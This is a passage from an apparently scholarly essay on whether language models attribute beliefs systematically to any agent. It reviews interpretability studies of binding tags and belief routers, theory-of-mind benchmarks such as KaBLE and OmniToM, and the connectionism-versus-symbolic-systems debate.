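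It is less clear what the model fetches. Prakash and colleagues suspect it fetches the ordering ID of the observed character, which it can then use to find her drink. Blocking attention from the second visibility sentence to earlier text still disrupted the result in layers where the model should already have identified the characters, so the model was apparently collecting something besides their identities at that sentence. But with only two characters, a tag that means "Carla" has the same effect as one that means "the other person". The second tag wouldn't pick out Carla in a story where Bob watches her but not a third character, Dev.

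### How far the lookback account extends

Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories, and the model had answered the questions about all of them correctly. Selecting stories this way is reasonable for studying how the model succeeds, but it can't explain the model's mistakes. Llama-3-70B-Instruct got about 95% of questions right when the characters couldn't see each other, and 92% when the story specified who could see whom.

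The stories draw on 103 characters, 21 containers and 23 things to put in them, which gives nearly 50,000 combinations. Eighty pairs of stories with two characters each can include at most 320 of these. The model is unlikely to have memorised so many combinations, but the averages would almost certainly not show a failure on a single combination.

Having only two characters also makes the task easier for a mechanism based on order, because each character is either first or last, and retrieval by position works best at the ends of long lists. In an appendix, Prakash and colleagues tried stories with three characters, three containers and three contents. All three models they tested succeeded when nobody could see anyone else, but none succeeded consistently when the story included visibility. They examined the internal workings of only Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using stories without visibility,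 and again found the binding and answer lookbacks. With two characters, this model and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct showed the same overall pattern as the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

The restaurant stories are also limited because nobody in them believes anything false. Bob is right about the bottle, and if he can see Carla, he is also right about the cup. So a model could answer by tracking who filled which container and who was watching, without representing a belief that conflicts with the facts.

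BigToM, a dataset by Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues, has more varied stories and does include false beliefs. Prakash and colleagues repeated several of their experiments on it with the 70-billion-parameter model. In one, the correct answer was "almond milk", the second of two possibilities in the story. They replaced the last token's vector with the one from an unrelated story, where the correct answer was the first possibility, "thrilling plot". The model then answered "oat milk", the first possibility in the milk story. The swap worked in layers 33 to 51, nearly the same range as in the restaurant stories. The visibility experiment also gave a similar pattern.

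They call these results preliminary because BigToM's stories are too hard to edit for some of the experiments. They also found that the model encodes the tags along quite different directions in the two datasets, so it may follow the same procedure in both without using the same internal structure. This is less of a problem for systematicity than needing a different structure for each character would be, but it means finding a slice in restaurant stories doesn't tell us where to look in others.

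### Where the model stores the believed colour

In a July 2026 preprint, Steele and colleagues directly address the conflict between belief and fact. In their main example, Anna believes the cup is blue, but it is red. They asked whether the model stores "blue" with a label marking it as only a belief, or selects the right colour when it reaches the question. They examined Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 models with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

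The researchers began with asserted and derived beliefs. For a derived belief, the text might say that Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben, so Carol should think the cup is blue. They searched for one slice of the model's activations that controls the answer for asserted beliefs and another that controls it for derived beliefs, then tested each slice on the other kind of belief. A score of 1 means a slice controls the other kind just as well as its own, and 0 means it does no better than a random slice.

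On base models, which haven't been further trained to follow instructions, the scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.97. So the models seem to store the colour in much the same way whether the text states the belief or leaves it to be inferred. Steele and colleagues call the place where the models store it the *value slot*. The match is imperfect, since only about three of each slice's eight dimensions line up closely.

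Instruction tuning made the overlap more lopsided in one model. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the slice for derived beliefs controlled asserted ones with a score of 0.89, but the score in the other direction was only 0.47. Steele and colleagues suggest that tuning enlarges the part of the representation involved in working out a belief. If so, tuning doesn't always have this effect, because the tuned OLMo-2 model's scores were nearly the same in both directions.

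Derived and asserted beliefs reach the slot in different ways. When the researchers edited the text so that the believer saw the other painter, the model's answer for a derived belief changed to the other colour in about 99% of cases. Adding or changing a sentence about visibility left asserted beliefs unchanged in 100% of cases for Qwen and 95% for Mistral. Derived beliefs therefore depend on what the text says the character saw, but editing the text can't show where in the model the inference takes place. Steele and colleagues take the lookback account to explain the inference, but they haven't located the step themselves.

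More surprisingly, the slot isn't specific to beliefs. When they took a slice that controls what Anna thinks and used it on questions about the real colour of the cup, it worked almost as well:

| Model | Control over the other kind of question |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.95 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.89 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.87 |

A random slice scored about 0.03. The result also held at five depths in Qwen2.5-7B, and when the stories were about materials instead of colours. So a swap that changes Anna's belief from blue to red doesn't show that we have found the model's representation of Anna's belief, because we may only have found where it stores colours.

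The vector at the colour word still carries information about whether the colour came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality. In one tuned Qwen model, a linear probe decoded this with perfect accuracy in layers 1 to 28. Here too, a probe can decode information that the tested slice doesn't use.

### Choosing between belief and reality

The model seems to choose between the two colours at the question. Steele and colleagues found a second pair of slices there, which they call *routers*. Suppose a text says that Anna believes the cup is blue, but that it is really red. Given only "The cup is", the model tends to answer "red". The researchers then insert a slice of the model's state from a separate text, in which someone believes, for example, that a bowl is green.

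If the slice carries a colour, the answer should become "green". If it makes the model use the belief instead of the fact, the answer should become "blue". In every test item, with all three kinds of model, the answer became the believed colour from the original story, not the colour from the other text. A slice for reality had the opposite effect on questions about belief.

The two routers seem to be separate. Each one, when used for the other's job, had at most 16% of the proper router's effect in the main results and at most 20% in the tuned Qwen model. A single mechanism with two settings would have produced much more overlap.

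An inserted slice can change an answer even if the model wouldn't normally use it, so they also removed the routers without inserting anything. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief router cut accuracy on belief questions from 96% to 0%, and removing the reality router cut accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2%. Removing a random slice of the same size had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the model uses the routers when it answers normally. In the one model where they tried it, the belief router also worked on questions with "reckons" and "is convinced", so it doesn't just detect the word "believes".

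One check failed in Qwen. Inserting the belief router into a question already about a belief should change nothing, but it sometimes disrupted the answer. Steele and colleagues attribute this to the inserted vectors differing slightly from those the model normally produces. In Mistral, the check was uninformative because inserting a random slice gave about the same result. The failure suggests that the inserted router isn't an exact copy of the one the model uses, but it doesn't invalidate the removal experiment.

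The experiments also use only a few sentence templates, with short names and a small set of colours. The researchers tested their slices on combinations they hadn't used in the search, which gives some evidence that the slot works for recombined parts. But the result is an average over fewer than 100 items, and the parts came from the same small set.

A more serious limitation for our question is that each of these stories asks about only one believer. The router could choose between Anna's colour and the real one without representing that the belief is Anna's. If the story also included Ben, who thought the cup was green, a router that just selected "the belief" wouldn't determine whether the model should give Anna's answer, "blue", or Ben's, "green".

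The character tags in the lookback account could bind each belief to its holder. In a simple combination of the lookback and router accounts, the model would use a character's tag to find the right belief, and the router to choose between that belief and reality. Steele and colleagues think the router may be close to one end of the lookback, the tag that the model carries to the question. But they changed the residual stream and not the attention that matches the tags, so they say a further test is needed before anyone treats the router and that tag as the same thing.

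### Beliefs, paintings and the past

Steele, Wen and Han (2026) ask in a companion preprint, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, whether the router is specific to belief. A cup can be red in reality but blue in a painting, in a dream or in the past. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier held that we understand all of these in the same way, by setting up a partial "mental space" and putting values in it. Formal theories of meaning usually treat them separately. "Yesterday" changes the time we are talking about, whereas "Anna believes" stops us from freely swapping two names for the same thing.

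The companion preprint found support for something like Fauconnier's view in three models with about 3 billion parameters. A slice that the researchers trained to select the colour in one kind of context also worked in others. For example, a slice trained on "if things were different" could select the colour that someone believed a thing to be, and one trained on the past worked for the future. On average, slices worked in other contexts in roughly 79% to 92% of cases, compared with 100% in their own context and 28% to 38% for random slices of the same size.

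This generality helps the model recombine contents. In stories with a cup and a bowl, the direction that distinguished "in the painting" from "in reality" at "cup" also did so at "bowl", with at least 88% accuracy. A similar direction carried over between properties, such as wealth and height. The model apparently doesn't need a new way to mark a context for each object or property.

But it makes the router look even less like a representation of who believes what. Each story in the main transfer experiment had one real colour and one other colour, so a slice that encoded "not the real one" could have worked in every context. Steele and colleagues interpret the results as showing that all these contexts share one mechanism, though they leave open whether the routers for two non-actual contexts, such as a belief and a painting, can be told apart.

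The companion preprint also found that an intervention can change what a model reports without changing what it infers. In one task, a rule sends blue and green things to Anna and red and brown things to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, one slice changed the colour that the model reported in every case but never changed the recipient. Another changed the recipient in every case but the reported colour in only 32%. The two effects were less separate in Falcon3-3B, where the first slice also changed the recipient about half the time.

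We attribute beliefs partly to predict what people will do. If a model represents that Ben thinks the key is lost, it should be able to infer that he will look for it. In the belief experiments, the model only has to name a colour, so even complete control over that answer might not change such inferences.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Steele and colleagues also studied nested belief, using stories in which Ben thinks the cup is blue and Anna knows it is red. The model has to output the colour that Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a slice trained on ordinary beliefs controlled the nested-belief answers with a score of 0.90, and a slice trained on nested beliefs controlled the ordinary-belief answers with a score of 1.00. So the model seems to store the colour in the same value slot at both levels.

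Steele and colleagues found different routers for ordinary and nested beliefs in a base model with 14 billion parameters. They used stories of deception in which the colour Ben believes something to be differs from the colour Anna thinks he believes it to be. Neither router affected questions about the other kind of belief. The two findings come from different models, and each was tested on only one model. Steele and colleagues describe the nested result as the least replicated of their findings.

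A model could fail the nested task even though it was able to combine the two levels of belief. Without help, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly only 9% of the time, usually giving the real colour, while the instruction-tuned version scored 94%. But the base version scored 99% or higher when the prompt walked it through the two steps, first what Ben believes and then what Anna makes of it.

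The companion preprint found the same arrangement, a shared slot with separate routers, in other combinations of contexts. One combination paired a past belief ("Alice used to believe the cup was blue") with Alice's present belief. The slot for her past belief controlled answers about her present one with a score of at least 0.90, but neither router affected answers about the other belief. The results were much the same for a painting of a photograph, a photograph of a painting, and a painting within a belief, each in at least two families of models.

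Steele and colleagues describe this as the model making a new router for each new combination. The model might build the router for "used to believe" from a part for the past and a part for belief, then reuse the part for the past in "used to doubt". Or the router for "used to believe" might have no separate parts, in which case being able to represent past beliefs and present doubts wouldn't help the model represent past doubts. The researchers' method can't distinguish these possibilities because it identifies only the differences between a past belief and a present one.

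The tested models also handled one combination badly. When the text said that someone *might* believe the cup was blue, the models often gave the cup's actual colour instead. This is a failure with a type of attribution, and nothing suggests that it depends on who the believer is.

### Which parts the experiments recombined

The restaurant stories and the stories about colours test quite different parts of the demand to attribute any belief to any agent:

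| What varies | Prakash and colleagues | Steele and colleagues, on belief | Steele and colleagues, on other contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 103 names, usually two per story | a few names, with one believer in question | a few names, with one believer in question |
| Content | 21 containers and 23 contents | a few objects and colours, and some materials | mostly colours, with other properties in probes |
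| Pairing | random, without separate scores | new combinations of parts from the search, without separate scores | new items, without separate scores |
| Roles | no swap of believer and topic | no swap of believer and topic | no swap of believer and topic |
| Attitude | believing | believing, in three wordings | believing, saying and dreaming, among other contexts |
| Depth | one level | two levels, in one model per result | past beliefs and paintings within beliefs |

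Zhu and colleagues used probes to read out either the protagonist's belief or the facts, but it is unclear from the descriptions of their work in these papers whether they paired each of several agents with each of several beliefs. Li and colleagues decoded the beliefs of both speakers in a dialogue, but didn't swap the beliefs between the speakers.

The best evidence for the lookback account comes from changing the agent. The model can replace Bob's tag with Carla's while keeping the container's tag, and it handles many different names. But the two characters never disagree about the same container. In Steele and colleagues' stories, usually one character's belief conflicts with the facts. Their nested stories come closest to a disagreement between two people, with Ben thinking that the cup is blue and Anna knowing that it is red. But because Anna's belief matches the facts, a model could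 identify the colour she believes the cup to be by looking up its real colour.

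## Do models attribute beliefs correctly when agents and contents are paired in new ways?

Prakash and colleagues studied the internal workings of models only on stories where the models answered correctly. To find where models go wrong, we need behavioural tests, which cover far more models and kinds of story. Researchers have varied the wording of the story, the agent in the question, the number of beliefs to report and the depth of nesting. They have rarely varied the pairing of agent and belief alone, so most of the evidence about new pairings comes from tests designed for another purpose.

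### Retelling the story

Tomer Ullman made the popcorn bag transparent in 2023 and showed that a model could pass a false-belief story but fail a slightly altered one. Researchers can guard against this by requiring a model to get a whole set of variations right. *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (Kosinski, 2024) tested 11 models on 40 such sets. Each set had eight scenarios: a false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character's belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. Reversing the popcorn story would mean putting chocolate in a bag labelled "popcorn", so the same character ends up with the opposite false belief. A model that guessed between two answers would get all eight right about once in 256 tries. The older models solved none of the sets.

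*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* uses a similar design with 41 open-weight models. It uses the same 192 passages as *Developmental Trajectories*. The passages vary in what the character saw, in whether the last sentence begins "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the", and in which of the two places the text mentions first. The model's answer is the place to which the model assigns the higher probability as the next word. A model that always chose the item's real location would score 50%, because the character knows the real location in half of the passages.

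The 41 models averaged 56.4%, only slightly better than a model would score by ignoring beliefs altogether. The best model scored 74.5%, and people who each completed one passage scored 82.7%. Only 14 models reliably gave different answers depending on what the character had seen. Scores rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters.

The researchers also ask whether people could learn to answer these questions from statistical patterns in language. Models trained on text help estimate how much such patterns can supply. For all 41 models, what the character had seen still helped predict people's answers after the researchers controlled for the model's probabilities, so the patterns these models learned don't fully explain how people answer. But they might explain a human bias, because both people and models attribute false beliefs more often when the last sentence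 says "thinks", and the size of the effect in people falls well within the range for models.

This bias makes the accuracy scores harder to interpret. We often say "thinks" instead of "knows" when someone may be wrong, so a model might learn to continue "John thinks the book is in the" with the place where the book isn't. It would then get false-belief stories right and true-belief stories wrong, no matter who John was. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, found a similar effect of "thinks" when they tested 17 open-weight models on the same passages. Before post-training, two of the Olmo2 models in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* beat chance on false-belief stories when the last sentence contained "thinks" and did worse than chance when it didn't.

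The 41 models in the main analysis had at most about 32 billion parameters and had to produce the next word without any reasoning, so we can infer little about current frontier models from their scores. But the effect of "thinks" shows how a model could answer correctly without considering whose belief it was.

### Asking about the other character

The original 192 passages test the belief of only one of the two characters. *Developmental Trajectories* adds a second set that tests the other character's belief. In one story, David puts some wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. In another version, David watches her move it. In the original passages, the question is where David thinks the wine is, and in the new ones it is where Marta thinks it is.

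| | The wine is in the garage | The wine is in the fridge |
|---|---|---|
| David | right if he missed the move | right if he saw the move |
| Marta | never right | always right |

Marta moved the wine herself, so what David saw should not affect the answer about her. But it did for Olmo2 13B, the model in the study whose behaviour looked most like belief attribution. When David had missed the move, the model gave a higher probability to Marta looking in the garage. It also favoured the garage when the question said "Marta thinks".

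David's false belief seems to have carried over into the model's answer about Marta. This is what we would expect from interference, as when a red T distracts a model that is searching for a green one. The error doesn't show that there is any agent and belief the model was unable to pair. A model could form all four pairings in the table and still confuse which two a story called for. The passages also can't show whether the model could attribute the belief about the garage to Marta when she held it, because she never does.

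### "I believe" and "Mary believes"

A much larger set of questions changes the agent and keeps the belief the same. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) introduced KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation), a benchmark with 1,000 statements, including false and sometimes absurd ones, attributed to the user, to James and to Mary. A typical question is "I believe that *p*. Do I believe that *p*?", where *p* is one of the statements. The answer should be "yes" whether or not *p* is true, and the model doesn't have to infer anything from what anyone saw.

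In the first version of their study, Suzgun and colleagues tested 15 models. The models confirmed that someone held a false belief 80.7% of the time when the believer was James or Mary, but only 54.4% of the time when it was "I".

The same group published a larger comparison of 24 models in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports how much worse the models did when a belief was false than when it was true. It counts GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and everything after it as newer:

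| Models | Drop for "I believe" | Drop for "Mary believes" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 38.6 | 15.5 | 23.1 |
| Newer | 34.3 | 1.6 | 32.7 |

If we read these as percentage points, the newer models resemble System 3 in the two-by-two test. They handle Mary's false beliefs almost as well as her true ones, and their accuracy falls sharply only when the user holds a false belief.

The generality constraint applies here because "I" refers to the user, who is to a model one more agent who can believe things. If a model can think of Mary as believing that people use only 10% of their brains, and can think of the user as believing other things, it must also be able to think of the user as believing what Mary does. A model that could never do this would violate the constraint in the way Evans had in mind.

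But a model may also answer wrongly because it corrects the belief instead of reporting it. James Zou, one of the researchers, gives the same example in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). If he tells ChatGPT that he believes people use only 10% of their brains and asks what fraction he believes they use, it asks for clarification and explains that the idea is a myth. Zou takes such results to show that models lack a complete and consistent picture of the user. He may be right, but a model that corrects a user's mistake has apparently registered it.

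A general reluctance to endorse falsehoods wouldn't explain why "I" is harder for models than "Mary". Both sentences contain the same false statement, and answering "yes" doesn't endorse it in either case. A habit of correcting the user would explain the difference, because the user could benefit from the correction, while Mary isn't part of the conversation.

Another possibility is that the model answers whether *p* is true instead of whether the user believes it, which *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) calls task confusion. Evans observed that someone who asks herself "Do I believe that *p*?" normally considers whether *p* is true, which suggests why this would happen with "I" in particular. A model that treated the user's question in the same way would answer "no" whenever *p* was false. If the weakness depends on phrasing, as the paper's title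 indicates, that also counts against a missing ability, because a model that couldn't attribute a false belief to the user should fail whether he wrote "I believe", "I think" or "I suppose".

The change from older to newer models also favours these explanations. If a general difficulty with representing false beliefs caused both drops, we would expect both to shrink as models improved. But the drop for Mary nearly disappeared, while the drop for the user barely changed. So the first-person gap probably reflects how models respond to users more than which beliefs they can represent. To rule out a missing ability, though, we would want to see the same models use the user's false belief in another way, such as to predict what he will do.

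None of these models is recent. Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify* lists o3-mini and Claude 3.7, both released in early 2025, among the 24. Zou found it surprising that even the reasoning models were inconsistent. Developers have changed how their models respond to users many times since those releases. If the gap comes from a tendency to correct people, it could close or widen without any change in what the models can represent.

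### Reporting everyone's beliefs

Most tests ask about one belief at a time, so a model can answer correctly while misrepresenting other beliefs in the same story. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model might correctly predict that Bob will look in the box, but represent him as thinking that Alice believes the ball is in the basket. Bob didn't see the move, so he should think Alice still believes the ball is in the box.

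Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) use this example in *OmniToM* to motivate a test in which the model has to report all the relevant beliefs in a story. The test covers 895 short stories about false beliefs, hints, tactless remarks, persuasion and the like. The model writes each attribution as an agent, a content and a number for the depth of nesting, and assigns plain facts about the story to a special agent called "world". The reference answers contain 22,343 attributions, about 25 per story.

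The researchers score the model's list with a measure called $F_1$, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the model's attributions that match a reference answer) and recall $R$ (the share of the reference answers that the model found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

If the reference has 25 attributions and the model lists 25, of which 15 match, then $P$, $R$ and $F_1$ are all 0.6. The best model scored about that, at 61.63%. In a second stage, models labelled whether each belief was true, how the agent had acquired it, who else had access to the information, and several other properties. The best accuracy was 85.95%.

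In the first stage, scores fell when models had to infer particular agents' beliefs from facts about the story. In the second stage, models had trouble classifying information as private to one agent, shared by some or known to everyone. Bawatneh and colleagues conclude that models have difficulty tracking which information each agent has. Both difficulties involve matching contents to agents, so the results are some evidence that models have a problem with pairing.

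But the score is a rough guide to what a model can represent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference answers, after the researchers had compared several models with human annotations of 21 other stories. People could easily disagree about which 25 beliefs in a story are worth listing. If a model doesn't list Bob's belief about Alice's belief, it may have been unable to form the attribution, or it may have left it out because it was obvious. The stories also don't swap beliefs between agents, so we can't tell whether a model that missed Bob's belief would have found it if Alice had held it.

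### Beliefs about beliefs

The generality constraint covers beliefs about other beliefs, and this is where researchers have come closest to controlling what a network has learned. In *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, Wang and Wang (2025) trained small transformers on false-belief stories that they generated themselves. The training questions asked only what one character believed. The researchers then asked what Oliver believed about Jack's belief, or what Jack believed about Oliver's belief about Bob's belief. Neither kind of question had appeared in training.

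Each story involved several characters, objects and containers, and the answer was always one of three or four containers. The main network, with 370 million parameters, learned to answer the ordinary questions almost perfectly. With three containers, where guessing would score 33%, it scored between 56% and 79% on beliefs about beliefs, depending on how complicated the stories were, and between 46% and 69% with one more level of nesting. The largest network, with 1.1 billion parameters, scored above 80% at both levels.

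Wang and Wang conclude that networks can generalize to nested beliefs without learning anything else first. But beating chance isn't enough to establish this, because in many stories Oliver is right about what Jack believes. If he were right in 60% of the stories, a network could score 60% by ignoring Oliver and giving Jack's belief as the answer.

Another of their results fits this suspicion. Adding a fourth container makes guessing harder, but it left accuracy on beliefs about beliefs almost unchanged, so the network's wrong answers weren't random guesses. It may have been following a rule that often gives the right container, such as answering about the wrong character, or it may have had a real ability to nest beliefs that failed on certain kinds of story. Scores on just the stories where Oliver is wrong about Jack would help decide between these explanations.

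Results for large language models are mixed. Street, Siy and colleagues, in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, wrote new questions about nested beliefs by hand and found that GPT-4 and Google's Flan-PaLM performed at or near the level of adults. Smaller models do much worse on Hi-ToM, a set of 1,200 questions about the locations of objects and nested beliefs about those locations. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found that three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters scored between 32.6% and 41.4%. Each question has 15 possible answers, so guessing would score under 7%.

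Saxena and colleagues then tried to find out how much of the failure they could repair. They placed up to four answered questions from the same group of stories in the prompt, without changing the model's weights:

| Model | Alone | With answered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.4% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.7% | 60.6% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 32.6% | 39.5% |

An improvement of 20 points from a few examples would be hard to explain if the model couldn't nest beliefs. But the examples may also have revealed some facts about the story, and Saxena and colleagues caution that such gains don't prove the model had the relevant knowledge all along.

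*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested models, including the more recent GPT-5, on a version of rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned about their opponents to different depths. GPT-5 adjusted its own depth of reasoning to the program it faced and outperformed people. Playing well requires anticipating what an opponent expects, but there is only one opponent and the expectations concern only three moves. The game therefore tests depth of reasoning but almost none of the variety in agents and contents that systematicity and the generality constraint are about.

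### Losing track of the story

A model that has to infer Ben's belief may get it wrong only because it misread the story, for example by missing that he left the room.

Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, tried to measure how many errors arise in this way by having a simple program, rather than the language model, keep track of what changed in each story. The model first translated the story into a formal notation for actions and their effects. The program then went through the actions in order, skipped any that were impossible (such as taking something out of a closed cupboard), and recorded the state of things after each one. Finally, the model used this record to answer the original question.

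On MuMa-ToM, a benchmark of 900 stories with several characters who act and talk, GPT-4o scored 41.8% when it reasoned step by step from the original text. It scored 79.6% with the translated actions alone and 88.8% with the full record, close to the human score of 93.5%. On FanToM, a set of conversations in which some people miss part of what the others say, it scored 74.7% with the translated conversation and 80.0% with the record, while people scored 87.5%.

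Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose points on such benchmarks mostly because they fail to follow the story rather than because they fail to reason about beliefs. But the overall scores combine questions about beliefs and goals, and the scores on belief questions alone complicate this conclusion. A third benchmark, MMToM-QA, is about a single person moving around a house.

| Model | One person, original text | One person, with record | Several people, original text | Several people, with record |
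|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 91.0% | 57.8% | 88.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 92.7% | 66.7% | 95.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 70.6% | 80.3% | 63.3% | 67.0% |

GPT-4o and Claude were already good at belief questions about one person, and most of their improvement on that benchmark came from questions about the person's goals. With several people, both did badly on belief questions without the record and well with it. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, improved only slightly. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, so we can't be sure that the number of people caused the difference. But that explanation fits the David and Marta example, where the difficulty was keeping two characters apart.

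Besides facts about the world, the record lists which objects each person has seen and which remarks each has heard. Someone who knows that Ben saw the cup when it was blue, and has seen nothing since, needs little more reasoning to work out what he believes about it. So the experiment doesn't show that models fail only at tracking the world. But it suggests that when GPT-4o or Claude has a record of what each person saw and heard, it can usually attribute the right belief to the right person. This would be surprising if the models were unable to combine certain agents with certain contents.

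Yi and colleagues also examined 40 of the questions that GPT-4o still got wrong. In 13 cases, the record was faulty. In the other 27, the record was correct but the model drew the wrong conclusion from it. In one story, Karen opens a microwave, sees some chips and leaves them there, and the model infers that she was looking for chips. The model identified the right person and the right chips but was wrong about what Karen wanted.

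Olmo2 13B made a more basic mistake with stories like the one about the wine. It could identify where the item was at the start and at the end, and that the second character had moved it. But when asked who had put the item in its first location, it tended to name the second character again. That question doesn't mention beliefs, so part of the model's mixing up of the two characters concerns who did what.

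A model can also attribute the right belief but fail to use it. Saxena and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B recognised what characters believed or knew in 99.4% of the stories in a benchmark called SimpleToM, but predicted their behaviour correctly in only 28.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers. Reminding the model of the character's state of mind raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour to 63.2%. If the researchers had tested only predictions of behaviour, they might have concluded that the model couldn't attribute the beliefs at all.

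Errors of these kinds can explain many failures to infer a belief from a story, but not the first-person gap in KaBLE, where the text states the belief outright and there are no events for the model to track.

### Holding out a pairing

The most direct test would combine many agents with many beliefs, keep some of the combinations out of training, and report the score on each. Nobody seems to have published such a test for belief attribution, though one would be easy to miss in such a large literature.

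Among tests of large language models, KaBLE comes closest to covering new pairings of agents and beliefs. It attributes the same 1,000 statements to three agents, and some of the statements are so absurd that "Mary believes that *p*" has probably never appeared in training data. The newer models' accuracy drops only slightly for Mary, which suggests that they can confirm that an agent holds a belief even when the pairing is new or the belief is implausible.

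However, a model can answer correctly without keeping track of who believes what. Only Mary appears in a question about Mary, and the correct answer is always "yes", so the model only needs to notice that the same statement occurs twice. This shortcut would fail if the text also said that James believed something else and some of the questions were about him. KaBLE also has no invented names, and its published averages could hide gaps. A drop of 1.6 points might mean that newer models do slightly worse on all of Mary's false beliefs, or that they always fail on about one in 60.

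Researchers who train small networks can choose exactly what goes into the training data. Wang and Wang held out 8 of their 120 story structures for testing. But a structure is an arrangement of characters and events, not a pairing of one character with one belief, so the other 112 could have included every such pairing. Wu and colleagues did hold out pairings when they trained a network on `k = 2` and similar assignments, and it handled the new ones well. But these pairings were of variables with numbers, and a variable can't be wrong about its value as Ben can be wrong about the cup.

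## Does a binding mechanism of this kind satisfy the two demands?

Even if nobody ever finds a pairing of agent and belief that a model gets wrong, we could still ask whether it gets them right in the way that systematicity and the generality constraint require. On the lookback account, the model gives each character a tag, stores a copy of the tag with whatever that character believes, and matches the copies when someone asks a question. One critic could object that such a tag has too little to do with the character, and another that a network with tags is only a copy of the symbolic systems that connectionists wanted to replace.

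### A person or a place in the text

In the restaurant story, Bob gets the tag "character 1" because the text mentions him first. Carla gets the same tag in any story that mentions her first, so the tag contains no information about either of them. It works like $x$ in algebra, which obeys the same rules whether it stands for 3 or 300. This helps with generality, because a model that needed a different tag for every name would have to learn to use each one, and it might learn to use Anna's with some beliefs and not others.

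However, the tag seems to represent a place in the text, not a person. If we retell the same events with Carla's sentence first, Bob's tag changes to "character 2", although Bob and his beliefs stay the same. On Evans's view, all our thoughts about Bob exercise a single ability to think of him. A critic could say that the model has no such ability, and that it can combine the first row of a table with the second column, where Bob happens to be in the first row.

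The critic is right about how the model assigns the tag, but that doesn't settle what the model can do with it. Court documents may call a woman "the first defendant" only because a clerk typed her name first. Lawyers who know who the phrase refers to can still use it to say anything about her that they could say using her name. The model has the equivalent of this knowledge if it stores Bob's tag together with his name, as Feng and Steinhardt propose. Its ability to represent Bob would then be the ability to get from his name to whatever tag he has in this story, and from the tag to the rest of what the story says about him.

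This reply works less well when a story refers to one person in several ways. If a text describes what "the waiter" saw and only later reveals that the waiter is Bob, the model may have given "the waiter" and "Bob" separate tags. Unless it connects them, it can't use what it stored about the waiter to answer a question about Bob. But within the content of Anna's beliefs, the model should keep the two descriptions separate if she doesn't know that the waiter is Bob. The restaurant stories don't test this, because each character has only one name.

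Retrieval by name, which models use alongside retrieval by position, answers part of the critic's complaint because Bob's name stays with him however we order the story. A name can also connect a character to facts in the model's weights. If a story says that Michael Jordan thinks the cup is blue, his name carries information about basketball that the tag "character 2" lacks. But a model may have learned to use some names better than others, a risk that tags avoid. And in a story with two Bens, the name "Ben" doesn't identify which character is meant.

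A model that uses both methods can rely on the tag when a name is unfamiliar, and on the name when a long list of characters makes the tag imprecise. The objection shows that the tag alone doesn't represent an agent, but this isn't much of a problem if the tag and the name together do.

To find out whether a model represents the agent separately, we need stories with more than one believer. Queloz, in *Beyond Interpretability and Explainability*, quotes Wittgenstein's remark that if there were only the proposition $\phi a$ and never $\phi b$, it would be superfluous to mention $a$. Similarly, when a story has only one believer, a model doesn't need to tag whose belief it is. The restaurant stories are therefore better evidence of how models represent agents than Steele and colleagues' stories about colours are.

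Feng and Steinhardt's experiments don't test the kind of recombination that Fodor and Pylyshyn described because, as Vegner and colleagues point out, the subject and object can't trade places in sentences like "Anna lives in Paris." Vegner and colleagues therefore regard binding vectors as a possible mechanism for systematicity, not a demonstration of it. To represent both that Anna thinks Ben is lying and that Ben thinks Anna is lying, a model has to use each person both as a believer and as part of what someone believes. Feng and Steinhardt's account doesn't guarantee that it can, because it allows different tag vectors for entities and attributes. In Li and Webb's small networks, swapping the tags worked less than half the time when tokens changed roles after training. Ordinary names appear in both roles throughout a large model's training data, which should help, but the experiments on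 tags don't show how much.

### Has the network only implemented a symbolic system?

If tags work like variables, Fodor could claim that he was right. A record such as "character 1, container 1, drink 1" looks like a row in a database, and using a tag to fetch a drink looks like following an address in a conventional computer's memory. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) similarly says that the transformer that learned to follow chains of variables uses its vectors as a form of addressable memory.

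Smolensky's proposal met with a similar response. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, describes it as a theory on which mental representations are vectors that encode classical trees, the branching structures that show how the parts of a sentence fit together. The second half of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma then applies. According to *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994), a network whose representations have structure would only describe how cognitive processes are implemented, and so wouldn't be informative about cognition itself.

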